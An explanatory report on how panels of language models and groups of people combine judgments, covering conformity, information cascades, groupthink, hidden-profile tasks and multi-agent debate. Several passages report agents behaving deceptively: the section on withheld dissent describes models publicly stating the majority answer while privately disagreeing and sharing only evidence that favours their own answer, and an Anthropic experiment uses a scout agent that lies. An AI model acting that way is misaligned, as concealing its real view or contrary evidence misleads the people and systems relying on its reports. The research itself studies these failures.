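
| Candidates shown | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
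| Three, generated separately | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Luna scored 5 points lower with three answers from the weaker panel than with none, and 15.5 points higher with three from the stronger panel. The measured benefit of diversity depends on whether three separate answers are compared with one answer repeated or with a single answer. With the weaker panel, Luna scored 2.7 points higher with three separate answers than with a repeated one, but 3.7 points lower than with a single one, so a developer could report the same panel as evidence for or against diversity. With the stronger panel, three separate answers gave gains of 3.3 points over a repeated answer and 6.7 over a single one.

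The comparisons give different results because repetition itself affects accuracy. Compared with showing a candidate once, repeating a wrong one lowered accuracy by 8.7 points in the weaker panel, and repeating a right one raised it by 5.8 points in the stronger panel. Luna may have treated repetition as agreement, which helps when the repeated answer is right. Kim regards this breakdown as exploratory and does not claim to have found the cause.

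Even the 15.5-point gain mostly did not come from combining answers. In an earlier run with a somewhat different set-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the three models in the stronger panel, scored 61.5 percent on FRAMES by itself, almost the same as the full panel's 62.0 percent. Luna's improvement may largely reflect access to a better model's answers. The stronger panel also had far more room to reason before answering, so the panels differed in more than their models.

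### Passing on answers without the evidence

Kim also tested panels whose members were given different evidence. For each of 180 FRAMES questions, one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, wrote three answers, each from a different packet of Wikipedia text. Luna scored 47.2 percent when given only these answers and 65.6 percent when given all the packets but no answers.

This is probably because many of the questions need facts from more than one packet. No member can work out the full answer to such a question alone, and a short answer doesn't pass on the facts behind it. If only one of the tenant's models had been given the landlord's letter changing the posting rule, and only another had been given the lease, both their dates might be wrong even though the two models together had all the facts needed.

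Giving Luna the packets as well as the candidate answers brought its FRAMES score back to 65.7 percent. On MultiHopRAG, another test that requires several documents, its score recovered only partly. Luna scored 91.0 percent with the evidence alone, 74.7 percent with the answers alone and 80.7 percent with both, so the members' answers lowered its score even when it had all the evidence.

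## How human groups converge, and when agreement misleads

When people learn one another's answers, those answers usually move closer together. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed six experiments in which groups estimated quantities before and after communicating. The spread of the estimates fell in 90 percent of 2,236 trials. Whether the group also becomes more accurate depends on why its members change their answers and whose answers they move towards.

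### Two reasons for conforming

Suppose the tenant has settled on 25 April, then hears two friends say 30 April. The tenant might switch because the friends may know something, which psychologists call informational influence, or because it is awkward to be the only one who disagrees, which they call normative influence. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that normative influence can change what people say in public without changing what they believe.

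The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Groups of seven to nine students looked at a line and said aloud, one after another, which of three other lines had the same length. The only real participant in each group answered last or next to last. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

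Students who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Together, the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave wrong answers in about 37 percent of the rigged rounds, though about a quarter of them never went along with the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect. Students erred in about 14 percent of rounds when they faced two opponents and about 32 percent when they faced three, and larger majorities added little.

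When one other member of the group gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often as when everyone else agreed. In one version, the dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's choice, and errors still fell to 9 percent. Much of the majority's power therefore came from being unanimous, though a dissenter of any kind may also have made the majority look less reliable as evidence.

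Since the right answer was obvious, most of the yielding was probably normative, but some participants told Asch afterwards that they had decided the others must be right. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with and without anonymity. According to Becker, people conformed in both versions, but significantly less when anonymous. Both kinds of influence therefore seem to have affected them. Either one makes a popular answer harder to interpret. *A normative theory of luck* explains that the answer's popularity may have grown because it was already popular, and may no longer reflect what people privately believe.

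### Information cascades

Groups can also agree on the wrong answer even when nobody feels pressure and everyone reasons correctly. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of people who choose one after another.

Suppose the residents of a building choose one after another between two removal firms, Ash and Birch, which start out equally likely to be the better one. Each resident has a private tip that is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others' tips. Residents can see earlier choices but not the tips behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

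The first resident follows their tip. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two tips then cancel out. If Ash is the better firm, the first two residents choose as follows.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both Ash | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both Birch | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| One of each | The remainder | 2/9 |

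Suppose that the first two residents chose Ash and the third has a tip for Birch. Two choices of Ash are 2.5 times as likely if Ash is better (5/9 against 2/9), and a tip for Birch is twice as likely if Birch is better. Together, the evidence favours Ash by 2.5 to 2, so the probability that Ash is better is about 56 percent. The third resident should therefore choose Ash despite the tip.

The fourth resident can work out that the third would have chosen Ash with either tip, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and chooses Ash, as does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade. If the first two choices differ instead, they reveal one tip for each firm. These cancel out, and the third resident follows their own tip, as the first did.

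Since a split only restarts the process, a cascade eventually forms, and the chance that it favors the worse firm is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7 (about 29 percent). A resident far down the line is therefore right about 71 percent of the time, only slightly more often than someone who follows a single tip. If 101 residents had instead pooled their tips and taken a majority vote, they would have picked the better firm more than 99.9 percent of the time.

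A hundred matching choices in a cascade contain no more evidence than the two that started it, so the cascade is easy to break. If a newspaper published one more tip for Birch, as reliable as the private ones, the odds in favour of Ash would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. The next resident with a private tip for Birch would then choose Birch, and choices would carry information again. Residents could avoid the problem by announcing their tips as well as their choices.

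The model applies only when people choose in sequence, have just a few options and see only what others chose. Numerical estimates are more informative because a person can shift slightly towards the others and still reveal something of their own view.

### Groupthink

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed groupthink, a theory of how close-knit groups of capable people make disastrous decisions. His cases were failures of American policy: the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He later added the Watergate cover-up. For contrast, he used the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he considered well handled. Many of the advisers in the missile crisis had also helped plan the Bay of Pigs invasion.

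Janis attributed groupthink mainly to cohesion, the members' wish to stay on good terms with a group they valued. He thought cohesion did harm when the group was also cut off from outside opinion, had a leader who promoted a favourite option, lacked a procedure for comparing alternatives, or was under stress from a threat or a recent failure.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options and makes no plans for failure.

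The theory became very popular, but later reviewers found little support for it as a whole. Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that most of the favourable evidence came from retrospective studies of known fiascos. Someone who already knows that a decision failed can easily find suppressed doubts in the records, but the records of a successful decision might contain just as many. Becker makes the related point that such case studies can't establish that groups are wise only when their members are independent.

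More systematic tests supported only parts of groupthink theory. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues had people rate historical accounts of government decisions on a common scale. Poor organisation and procedures were associated with symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and external threat were not. In Flowers's 1977 laboratory experiment, teams whose leaders pushed their own solution early proposed fewer options, while cohesion made no clear difference. Friendly relations within a group are therefore weak evidence that it has agreed too soon, and a leader announcing a preference before anyone else has spoken is better evidence.

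### Narrower estimates without a better average

Experiments with numerical questions can measure things that historical cases cannot, because the researchers know the right answer and what each person thought beforehand. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for estimates close to the truth.

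Between rounds, the students saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and every answer for the last two. The payments gave them no reason to agree, so any influence should have been mainly informational.

When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues measured that error with the geometric mean because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary mean. For the question about the number of murders, the true figure was 198, the geometric mean of the first guesses was 174, and the ordinary mean was 838.

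The narrowing also pushed the truth towards the edge of the range of estimates. When students saw each other's estimates, an interval around the middle estimate had to include about one more estimate on each side before it contained the right answer. Yet these students became more confident than those who hadn't seen the others' estimates. An outsider who took the group's agreement and confidence as signs of accuracy would have been misled.

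Even so, the individual students improved. If the spread of estimates shrinks and the error of their average stays the same, the ambiguity decomposition implies that individual estimates must, on average, be closer to the truth. Becker reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this improvement.

The earlier example, with estimates of 90, 100 and 140 and a true value of 120, shows how much the two measures can differ.

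| What happens | Squared error of the average | Members' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 100 | 566.7 |
| All move halfway to the average of 110 | 100 | 216.7 |
| All adopt 100 | 400 | 400 |
| All adopt 90 | 900 | 900 |

When everyone adopts 100, the group's average becomes less accurate, but the members' estimates become more accurate on average. The members do worse on average only if the squared error of the group's average rises by more than the spread of their estimates falls. In the six experiments that Pilgrim and Becker examined, people who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average had become less accurate. But when the average got worse in groups where one person had an especially prominent position, people who revised were no more likely to improve than to get worse.

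Which measure matters depends on what the group is for. Twelve investors who each make their own decision may benefit from comparing forecasts. A committee that has to produce one forecast may gain nothing from comparing them, and it loses the wide spread from which it could have seen how little its members knew.

### Who carries weight

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more favourable result than the Zurich experiment. The study, described in detail in Becker's thesis, had 1,360 participants, who estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most belonged to networks of 40, in which they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could then revise their own answer twice.

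In 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections. The standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43 percent, much as in Zurich, but this time the average error of the group's mean also fell, by 10 percent. Individual errors fell by 23 percent. Control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no significant change in the accuracy of the group's mean.

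In 13 centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the others, and the result depended on that person's first estimate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when that estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it was on the other side. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 105 pulls the group towards the truth, and one who says 70 pulls it away. Overall, the centralised networks did not reliably improve.

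Becker used a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' estimates. People whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, which gave those estimates more weight. This helps explain why the decentralised groups improved, since equal connections with equal influence would have left the mean unchanged.

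For example, suppose three people estimate a distance of 120 kilometres at 60, 90 and 120. In each round, they all replace their estimate with a weighted average of the group's latest estimates. Two of them give their own estimate half the weight, and the third, who is more stubborn, gives their own 80 percent. Each person splits the remaining weight equally between the other two. In the estimate the group converges on, the stubborn person's first estimate has 5/9 of the weight, and each of the others' has 2/9.

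| Who is more stubborn | Where the group settles |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 |
| The person who said 120 | 100 |
| The person who said 60 | 80 |

Stubbornness helps a group only if the more accurate members are the stubborn ones. In the decentralised networks, the groups whose accurate members revised least also improved the most. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose using people's resistance to influence to improve a group's estimate.

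But accurate people are not always the stubborn ones. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) put 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20. Half the groups saw one another's estimates over several rounds, much as in the Delphi method for polling experts, and the other half talked in an online chat for three minutes. The mean estimate became more accurate in 45 percent of the groups that exchanged estimates and 54 percent of those that talked, and neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent.

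So the gain in the 2017 experiment was not a general effect of decentralised networks. Becker had suggested that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement, but the larger experiment, with 100 groups exchanging numbers, showed no improvement either. In that experiment too, groups tended to improve when the accurate people were the stubborn ones and to get worse when they were not.

Discussion added another source of unequal influence, because some people talked more than others. Groups were more likely to improve if the most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the true answer. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so whether they pulled the group towards the true answer was largely a matter of luck.

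The odds that discussion would improve a group's mean estimate depended on how the first estimates were distributed. Suppose five people say 80, 90, 100, 110 and 320, with a mean of 140. If the truth is 100, four of the five would pull the mean in the right direction, so a group dominated by a random member will probably improve. If the truth is 200, only the person who said 320 would pull it in the right direction. In the experiment, discussion improved the mean in 69 percent of groups when most first estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth, and in 40 percent when most were on the opposite side. In groups that only exchanged numbers, the majority's side made little difference.

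*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. Unequal influence tended to help when the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, and to hurt when they were spread more evenly around the middle. A few very high guesses can dominate a simple average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. This is a rather weak argument for having a leader, because a group could also limit the effect of extreme guesses by taking the median.

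### Many small discussions

Each of these experiments tested whether a group improved on its own first average. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, instead studied the effect of averaging the conclusions of several groups that had discussed a question separately. Their participants were 5,180 people in the audience of an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

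The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers, a total of 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Navajas and colleagues later repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four student groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the event.

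How can twenty people beat thousands? Averaging cannot remove a crowd's shared bias, but the groups' agreed answers were somewhat less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. Suppose that individuals share a bias of 20, so that even an unlimited crowd has a squared error of 400. If discussion cuts the bias to 10, but each group's answer has a random variance of 1,000, one group has an expected squared error of 1,100, two have 600 and four have 350. (These figures are invented and assume that the groups' random errors are independent.)

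The success in Buenos Aires also depended on having several groups. The answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten independent first answers. This fits Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát's finding that discussion did not reliably improve a single group, so the Buenos Aires result is no reason to trust any one group that has reached agreement.

Discussion made answers more alike within each group but drove the groups further apart. Averaging the final individual answers of people from different groups therefore produced 26 percent less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had talked to one another. The average of five people's final answers, each from a different group, was enough to beat the average of everyone's first answers.

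Having a second try accounted for little of the benefit. On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, the average of the second answers had an error less than 3 percent lower than the average of the first. The groups also did not seem to be applying a simple formula. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven formulas, including taking the median, following the most confident member and giving more weight to people who resisted influence, and all seven were less accurate than the real groups. The students in the laboratory rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they had reached agreement. People may not remember accurately how they agreed, but the rating is consistent with the simulations.

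The experiment did not compare four groups of five with one discussion among twenty people, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from keeping the groups separate and how much from their small size. Participants could also reason about the questions from everyday knowledge, for example by comparing the Eiffel Tower with a familiar building. A minute's discussion may help less when the answer depends on a fact that only one member knows.

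## Facts that only one member holds

A group can choose badly even when its members together have all the facts they need. In a task called a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are each known to only one member. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Researchers have since given it to many groups of people and, more recently, to groups of language models.

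### Three ways out of a village

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one, four agents act as the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill after heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one that the others don't.

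| | West City | East Town | North Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents know | The route crosses a bridge. Hotels are ready with supplies. | The route goes through a tunnel. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. |
| Only one agent knows | The river is just below the bridge. | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. | |
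| Only one agent knows | A dam upstream is about to release water. | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. | |

The right answer is North Hill, although it looks like the worst choice to each agent. Water from the dam will flood the bridge and the fire blocks the tunnel, but cars can still use the driveway. Working this out takes all four private facts. The agent that knows the river is high has no reason to expect more water, and the agent that knows about the dam doesn't know how high the river is. Similarly, one agent knows where the truck was going and another knows about the fire.

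Voting can't solve this problem, because when every member starts with a wrong answer, the right answer gets no votes (the panel's oracle accuracy is zero). On this task and two similar ones, copies of GPT-4.1 gave the right answer less than 1 percent of the time before discussion.

Hidden profiles can also arise when members simply weigh pros and cons. In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. The other facts are divided among them, so each judge knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Each judge therefore sees more weaknesses than strengths in A and more strengths than weaknesses in B. Adding up their scores still favours B, because the total includes each shared fact three times and each private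 fact once.

### How people handle hidden profiles

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups that brought more of their private facts into the discussion made better decisions (a correlation of 0.56), as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The share of the discussion that groups spent on private facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25).

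Groups can fail to mention most of the facts that only one member holds. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three people to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each member had two facts about the best candidate that the others lacked, six in all. The 46 groups that worked without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six, and only 32.6 percent of these groups agreed on the best candidate.

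By chance alone, a group is more likely to mention a shared fact than a private one, because more members can bring it up. If each of four members independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent of the time.

Once someone has mentioned them, shared facts also influence the group more than private ones, because other members can confirm a fact only if they already know it. Confirmation makes a fact seem more accurate and relevant and encourages the group to repeat it.

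Many groups also spend their time negotiating over preferences instead of exchanging facts. With a hidden profile, hardly anyone prefers the right option at first, so the group can settle quickly on a wrong one. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some groups exchanged facts before preferences and others did the reverse. Forty percent of the groups that started with facts chose the right option, compared with 7 percent of those that started with preferences.

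An early preference can lead people to a worse choice even without discussion. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave people one list of facts about three applicants for a professorship and asked for their favourite. The participants then read two more lists, which completed the information, and chose again. Only 25 percent picked the best applicant, compared with 78 percent of people who read all three lists before making any choice. The percentages come from only 16 and 18 people, respectively, but the difference is large.

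The likely reason is that people look harder for flaws in facts that contradict their first choice. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail at a hidden profile even if they exchanged every fact. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If each of three members has a 25 percent chance of recognising the best applicant, and one such member is enough to convince the others, then 42 percent of groups will fail (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

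Córdova and colleagues also tested a language model as a facilitator. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, but wasn't told which candidate was best. Of the facilitated groups, 56.5 percent agreed on the best candidate. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose that candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from a last dissenter joining a correct majority. Private messages to each member worked as well as messages to the whole group, but didn't significantly increase the number of private facts that members shared.

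### Groups of models on HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models, each in groups made up of its own copies. After discussion, the agents chose the right option 30.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. This selection helps explain why agents did badly before discussion and well with full information, but it doesn't explain why discussion helped so little.

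The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1 percent after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Models that did better when given all the facts did not reliably do better as groups.

In further tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, including the evacuation, a single agent given all the facts scored 73.3 percent.

| Change to the discussion | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
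| An extra agent summarises what the others have said | 10.0% |
| The prompt warns that agents have different facts | 36.7% |
| The prompt asks agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2% |
| Every agent lists all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The agents could use the private facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. Summaries didn't help because they could only repeat what someone had already mentioned. Requiring agents to list their facts was much more effective than simply asking them to share everything. The standard prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which may have forced agents to choose which of their eight facts to mention.

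This appears to contrast with Faulmüller's experiment, in which most people still chose wrongly after reading every fact. But the facts in the evacuation task rule out two of the routes, whereas Faulmüller's participants had to weigh the applicants' strengths and weaknesses against each other.

People did better than GPT-4.1 at getting private facts into the discussion. Li, Naito and Shirado gave the same three tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes. The share of right answers rose from 12.5 percent before the discussion to 38.5 percent afterwards, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 did better than people when both had all the facts, but worse than people after discussion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar difference on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. When only one member had initially picked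 a certain card, groups of people almost always brought it up early, while groups of models often never mentioned it.

Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents generally gained less accuracy from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six improved more than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each size above four.

Larger groups also had a harder job, because the instructions for generating tasks called for one private fact per member and required every one to be necessary. If each fact has an 80 percent chance of coming up, all of them come up 51 percent of the time in a group of three and 21 percent in a group of seven. The results therefore don't show that adding members makes a group worse at finding a fixed set of facts.

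### When members who are right keep quiet

A group can also fail when some members have enough evidence to find the right answer alone. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model what happens to such a minority. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own answer instead, agents that see an answer different from theirs may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads agents to the right answer.

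When nearly everyone is wrong, a small minority that is right grows only if correction outweighs adoption:

(1 − c)γ > ca

The minority grows if c, the fraction of the time that agents withhold their answers, is below γ/(γ + a), because γ(1 − c) is then larger than ac. For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 55 percent. If agents withhold their answers 40 percent of the time, γ(1 − c) is 0.36 and ac is 0.20, so the minority grows. At 70 percent, the two values are 0.18 and 0.35, and the minority dies out.

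Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden profiles. To measure an agent's private answer, they asked it the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. The further a group's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, the less discussion helped. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, while instructions to value cohesion increased it.

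Making agents always state their private answers increased the gains from discussion for only one of four models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason before answering withheld less than other models but were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer. Turning their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. These models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and keep contrary evidence to themselves, much like people who negotiate over preferences. The agents could post only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could argue freely.

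### Whether to trust a lone voice

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a hidden-profile experiment with its Claude models. Groups of four agents voted between two options, such as two investments or two properties, in 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority in about 85 percent of episodes for Mythos 5 but in only 17 to 36 percent for the other models, below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

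Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence. HiddenBench found no reliable link between the two, and most of the improvement in Anthropic's results comes from one model. Still, Mythos 5's score shows that models can overcome most of the problem, at least when choosing between two options.

Giving more weight to a lone dissenter would help in a hidden profile, but it would also make a group easier to mislead. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, route accuracy fell to about 62 percent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5.

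Anthropic argues that making a model generally more trusting or more sceptical would improve its result on one task and worsen its result on the other. An agent does better on a hidden profile when it trusts one source against an apparent consensus, but better on the scout task when it discounts one source.

A model can still do well at both, as Mythos 5 did, if it can judge which sources deserve trust. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. But in a hidden profile, only one member knows the decisive fact, so the others can't confirm or contradict it from memory. A source they can check would help. In the lease example, the dissenting model can quote the clause about posting, and the others can look it up.

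### When panel members have different evidence

Hidden profiles hardly matter for a panel whose members all receive the same prompt and documents, because every model has the same facts, even if one may notice a clause that the others miss. The problem becomes serious when each model runs its own web searches or reads different files. Even then, it does harm only if the facts they share point to the wrong answer. The experiments create this condition by design, so they can't be used to estimate how often real panels face it.

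Giving panel members different evidence may even be useful. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents per question. They gave all three copies of GPT-5.4 mini the more relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The panel's answer was an average of the second forecasts, with more weight on those closer to 0 or 100 percent.

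The argument for dividing the evidence is that it makes errors less correlated. Let s be the share of the documents that everyone sees. Suppose that each agent's error is s times a common error plus (1 − s) times an error of its own, with equal variances and no correlation between these parts. The error correlation is then

ρ = s²/[s² + (1 − s)²]

The formula gives 1 when all agents see every document and 0.5 when they share half the documents. It accounts for neither the bias that copies of one model share nor the accuracy an agent may lose by seeing fewer documents.

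The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half the documents shared, two rounds with reasons | 0.178 |
| All documents shared | 0.193 |
| Only 30 percent of documents shared | 0.191 |
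| Half shared, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Half shared, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |
| Half shared, three rounds | 0.196 |
| Standard debate with the same evidence for all | 0.202 |

Dividing the documents did not help by itself, since a single model without special prompting scored 0.201. The agents had to exchange reasons, which included some of the private evidence. This fits Kim's finding that a combining model did much worse with the members' short answers than with the evidence behind them. The third round made the forecasts worse, which Li, Tao and colleagues attribute to the agents moving towards consensus after they had already shared most of the private evidence.

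The advantage over sharing all documents is less certain than it looks in the table. In three runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the main arrangement averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Sharing all documents scored 0.193, only 0.004 worse, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The conditions were also much easier than in HiddenBench. Every agent had the most relevant documents, nobody had chosen the documents to mislead, and the procedure automatically passed on each agent's reasons. A developer whose models search separately can't count on the first two conditions, but can require every model to list the facts and sources it found before any model recommends an answer.

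## What happens when models discuss before answering

When panel members hold different evidence, discussion can pass on facts that a vote would lose. Most experiments on debate between models lack this advantage because every model receives the same question and material. Discussion can then help only if the models find mistakes in one another's reasoning. It also has to do better than a vote on the models' initial answers, which takes less computation.

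### The standard procedure

In a standard debate, the models answer alone and then revise over several rounds. In each round, every model receives the question again with all the models' latest answers and reasoning, including its own, and an instruction to use these as advice. A majority vote settles any disagreement left at the end. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

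Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate the procedure with an arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 gems.

| Round | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225, after guessing that there are 40 rubies | 595 |
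| 2 | 560, with the right number of rubies but 35 too few emeralds | 595 |
| 3 | 595 | 595 |

The first copy adopted part of the correction in round two and the rest in round three. Its last message states agreement with the other copy but includes no new calculation, so a reader can't tell whether it checked the sum or just accepted the other copy's answer.

### Early gains and a missing comparison

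Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, a single copy scored 67.0 percent, a vote of three copies scored 69.0 and a debate scored 81.8. On school mathematics, the scores were 77.0, 81.0 and 85.0, and the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlap. In some debates, all the copies started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, which no vote could have achieved.

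These results made debate popular, but the comparison favoured debate because the vote used three answers while the debate produced at least six. On MMLU exam questions, debate scored 71.1 percent and a single copy scored 63.9 percent, but Du and colleagues didn't report a score for voting.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of debate with other ways of using repeated answers, mainly with GPT-3.5. No method was best on all seven sets of questions, and debate did not reliably beat the alternatives. On medical licensing questions, the best version of Du's procedure scored 64 percent, while the best method without debate scored 65 percent at a lower cost. Debate was also unusually sensitive to its settings, so a version tuned on one set of questions could do poorly on another.

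Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran the most direct test in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven sets, and counted the votes before and after discussion. The table gives average accuracy for two small models.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
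| Three rounds, then a vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate usually beat a single answer, but a vote without discussion did better still, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the vote's lead over the two-round debate came entirely from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99 percent and the debate 76. On the other six sets, the vote scored 73.2 percent and the debate 73.4. For Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven sets.

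A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result on school mathematics, where the vote scored 94.3 percent and the best debate 94.0. The clearest exception came when Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, the debate then scored 84.2 percent and the vote 82.4, a difference of five questions out of 272.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

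Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of learning from others. An agent has a weight for each possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

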